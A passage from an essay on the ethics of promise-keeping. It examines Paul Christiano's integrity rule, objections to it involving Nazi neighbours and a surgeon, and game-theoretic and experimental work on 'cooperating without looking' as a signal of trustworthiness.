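Suppose a kidnapper frees you because you promise to send him 10 later, and staying captive would have cost you 100. If you pretend that he knew your plans when he was deciding whether to free you, you should pay, as Parfit's hitchhiker should. But if you pretend that he knew them before he seized you, he might have left you alone. Let *k* be the probability that he would have seized you anyway and refused to let you go. A policy of not paying then costs you 100*k* on average, and a policy of paying costs you 10, so you should break the promise if *k* is below one tenth. Most people think that such a promise doesn't bind you, whatever *k* is.

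Parfit's example of the man with the coconut shows how badly ignoring threats on principle can go. Christiano doesn't carry his rule that far. He says he wouldn't bomb Moscow in response to an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being vindictive guarantees peace. In 2016 he was willing to harm people who had wronged him because they thought they could do so safely, even if harming them did no direct good. Six years later he wrote that he was mostly unwilling to do this unless they had agreed to it, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

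If you have promised to act as a lookout for burglars, whether you should keep the promise depends on what you want. The burglars wouldn't have relied on you if they had known you would back out. A consequentialist who wants fewer burglaries will welcome that effect and break the promise, whereas someone who wants a share of the loot will keep the promise.

Christiano will probably lie if someone asks him a question and declining to answer would reveal the answer. A commenter suggested also declining some harmless questions, so that nobody could tell which ones mattered. Christiano treats a promise as one consideration among others, which means other considerations can outweigh it. In his experience, the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them, and he thinks someone bound only by the literal content of their word is not much more useful as an ally than someone with no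 scruples. He would rather be someone people can expect to be glad they dealt with.

### Hostile neighbours

On Christiano's rule, what you should do depends on how people would react if they knew, and some people react badly to decent acts. In a 2017 post, *Taking integrity literally*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman asks what the rule implies if Anne Frank's family is hiding in your attic and you benefit in many ways from cooperating with your Nazi neighbours. The neighbours would be appalled to know that you were the kind of person who hides Jews. Taken literally, the rule also has you pretend that the police know, and they would search your house. The rule could therefore hardly ever support an act that has to be secret to succeed.

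Christiano replied that you need only imagine your neighbours learning that you would behave subversively *if* you were a dissident or had drastically different views of what is good. They needn't learn that you actually are a dissident.

Benjamin Hoffman answers that letting Nazis believe this isn't safe either. Groups that demand conformity punish people who seem to have principles of their own, even those who agree with the group. He thinks a rule based on what other people would think fails as soon as a sufficiently violent gang demands that you give up your principles.

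Christiano's reply also seems to excuse too many people. A farmer could claim that her neighbour learns only that she would leave *if* she thought little of his claim on her. That is true of nearly everyone, so knowing it would hardly have deterred him from helping. To require her to stay, the rule must describe her by what she does given her actual views. By that standard, the householder is someone who hides families from Nazis.

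Hoffman thinks your neighbours' disappointment should have practical weight but little or no moral weight. He suspects the important distinction is between the cooperative parts of a relationship, where you try to reveal information, and the adversarial parts, where you try to conceal it. Enemies can have both, since even armies at war need to be able to communicate about surrender. This distinction seems to separate the harvest case from the kidnapping case better than asking what the other person would have done. But he offers it only as an intuition, and a farmer who wants to leave may easily decide that her neighbour has become an adversary.

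### Would you choose this surgeon?

Suppose you clear the field because you are following Christiano's rule. On Hawley's account, you are trustworthy if you meet your commitments, whatever your motive. But Jones would want your neighbour's dependence on you to motivate you directly.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, a 2022 forum post, gives a reason to care about the motive. In its example, two excellent surgeons, Andrew and Bob, work in a city where killing one healthy patient for organs could save several others. Andrew would never do it because he finds murder almost unthinkable. Bob would never do it because the risk of discovery is too great, for him and for the reputation of consequentialism. Most people would probably rather have Andrew operate on them, since Bob might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that nobody would find out.

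If Bob followed Christiano's rule, he would pretend that everyone knew, so a low risk of discovery wouldn't tempt him. But someone who values integrity only for its results may still find an argument later that it doesn't apply in a particular case. The neighbour with the coin gives one such argument.

The post proposes that Bob should, if he can, adopt a side constraint, a limit on what he will do that good results don't override. He could remain a consequentialist about everything else. This is worth doing only if the extra trust outweighs what he loses by sometimes passing up the best result. The change also has to be nearly irrevocable and come with a deep sense that murder is wrong. Otherwise, patients may suspect that a strong enough reason would undo it.

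One commenter asked why Bob shouldn't pretend to be like Andrew. The reply was roughly the one Gauthier gave in 1986, that other people can tell what we are like. Another commenter compared the proposal to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because of the possible reward, and doubted that people can make themselves believe something because it would be useful.

Some evidence suggests that people do prefer Andrews. Across five studies, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, found that people who made characteristically deontological judgments, which treat some acts as wrong even when the results would be good, seemed more trustworthy to others and received more trust in economic games. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, explained the lower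 trust in consequentialists by saying that one might, under some circumstances, decide to break the rule with *you*. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that earlier research used a limited set of dilemmas, and they report exceptions to the pattern.

It also depends on what the trustor could lose. Your neighbour only needs to be a little over 10% confident that you will return the help, so they should help you even if there is a one-in-twenty chance that you will argue yourself out of helping them in return. A patient could lose her life, so if she is choosing between equally skilled surgeons, she has reason to avoid even a tiny extra risk.

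### Leaving the envelope closed

A consequentialist can also reply that the best policy may include not looking for exceptions. *Cooperate without looking* (Moshe Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains how this could earn trust. It notes that we like colleagues who agree at once to proofread a paper and are wary of those who first ask how many pages it has.

In their model, a player receives an envelope in each round that contains the amount she would get by defecting. She can open it or leave it closed before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, and then decides whether to continue.

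Suppose she gets 10 for cooperating, and there is an 80% chance of another round as long as her partner stays. Lasting cooperation is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 to her. The envelope contains 20 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise, which averages 28. If she looks and sees 100, she will defect, because 100 is more than 50. If she never looks, she compares 50 with 28 and cooperates.

Say her partner gains 10 when she cooperates and loses 100 when she defects. If she defects only when she sees 100, he averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 a round and would rather not deal with her. So he can do well by leaving anyone who opens the envelope, and she then does best by keeping it closed.

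In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) tested a similar idea online. Participants could pay to help someone whose partner had cheated them, and could first check how much it would cost. Later, in a Trust Game, helpers who hadn't checked returned 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for those who had. Observers sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, though the evidence that observers trusted the first group more was mixed. Not checking therefore seems to be a weak sign of trustworthiness. According to *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), people also cooperate without calculating partly to impress observers.

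In the model, the reward for not looking comes in later rounds, and no rounds follow your last harvest. Moshe Hoffman and colleagues also describe a version in which the player learns how likely another round is only by looking. People might then learn not to check whether anyone can repay them, which could explain why a farmer never asks herself whether she will see her neighbour again. But if you have already sold your farm and worked out that leaving is worth 10 more, you have looked, so this explanation doesn't apply to you.

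You would then need a policy of not *acting* on arguments for exceptions. *What Deontological Bars?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a reason for such a policy. Suppose you are sure that assassinating a bad elected leader would make the world better. Far more people think they can predict this than actually can, so you should either suspect that you are deceiving yourself or recognise that the only stable rule is for everyone to refuse, including those who are right.

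For example, suppose one case in a hundred is a genuine exception and you always recognise it, but you also talk yourself into an exception in a tenth of the other cases. An argument that convinces you will then be right only about 9% of the time. This is a strong reason to distrust clever arguments for betrayal in ordinary life. In the harvest case, though, you haven't made a mistake, by stipulation.

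Alexander also finds it hard to say when a constraint stops applying. The rule "act only as you would want everyone to act" seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army. He considers a rule against being the first to break a working norm, but worries that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has stopped working. A farmer could likewise point to a few neighbours who never returned help and decide that nobody in the district keeps faith any more.

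Christiano wrote in 2016 that he usually doesn't do the calculation and just tries to act with integrity. By 2022 he thought he had engaged in some motivated reasoning when he tried to justify ordinary moral norms by their consequences. He found several of the consequentialist arguments stronger than before, but no longer thought they were the most important justification. This should probably reassure people who deal with him, because he kept trying to act with integrity after losing some confidence in his original case for it.
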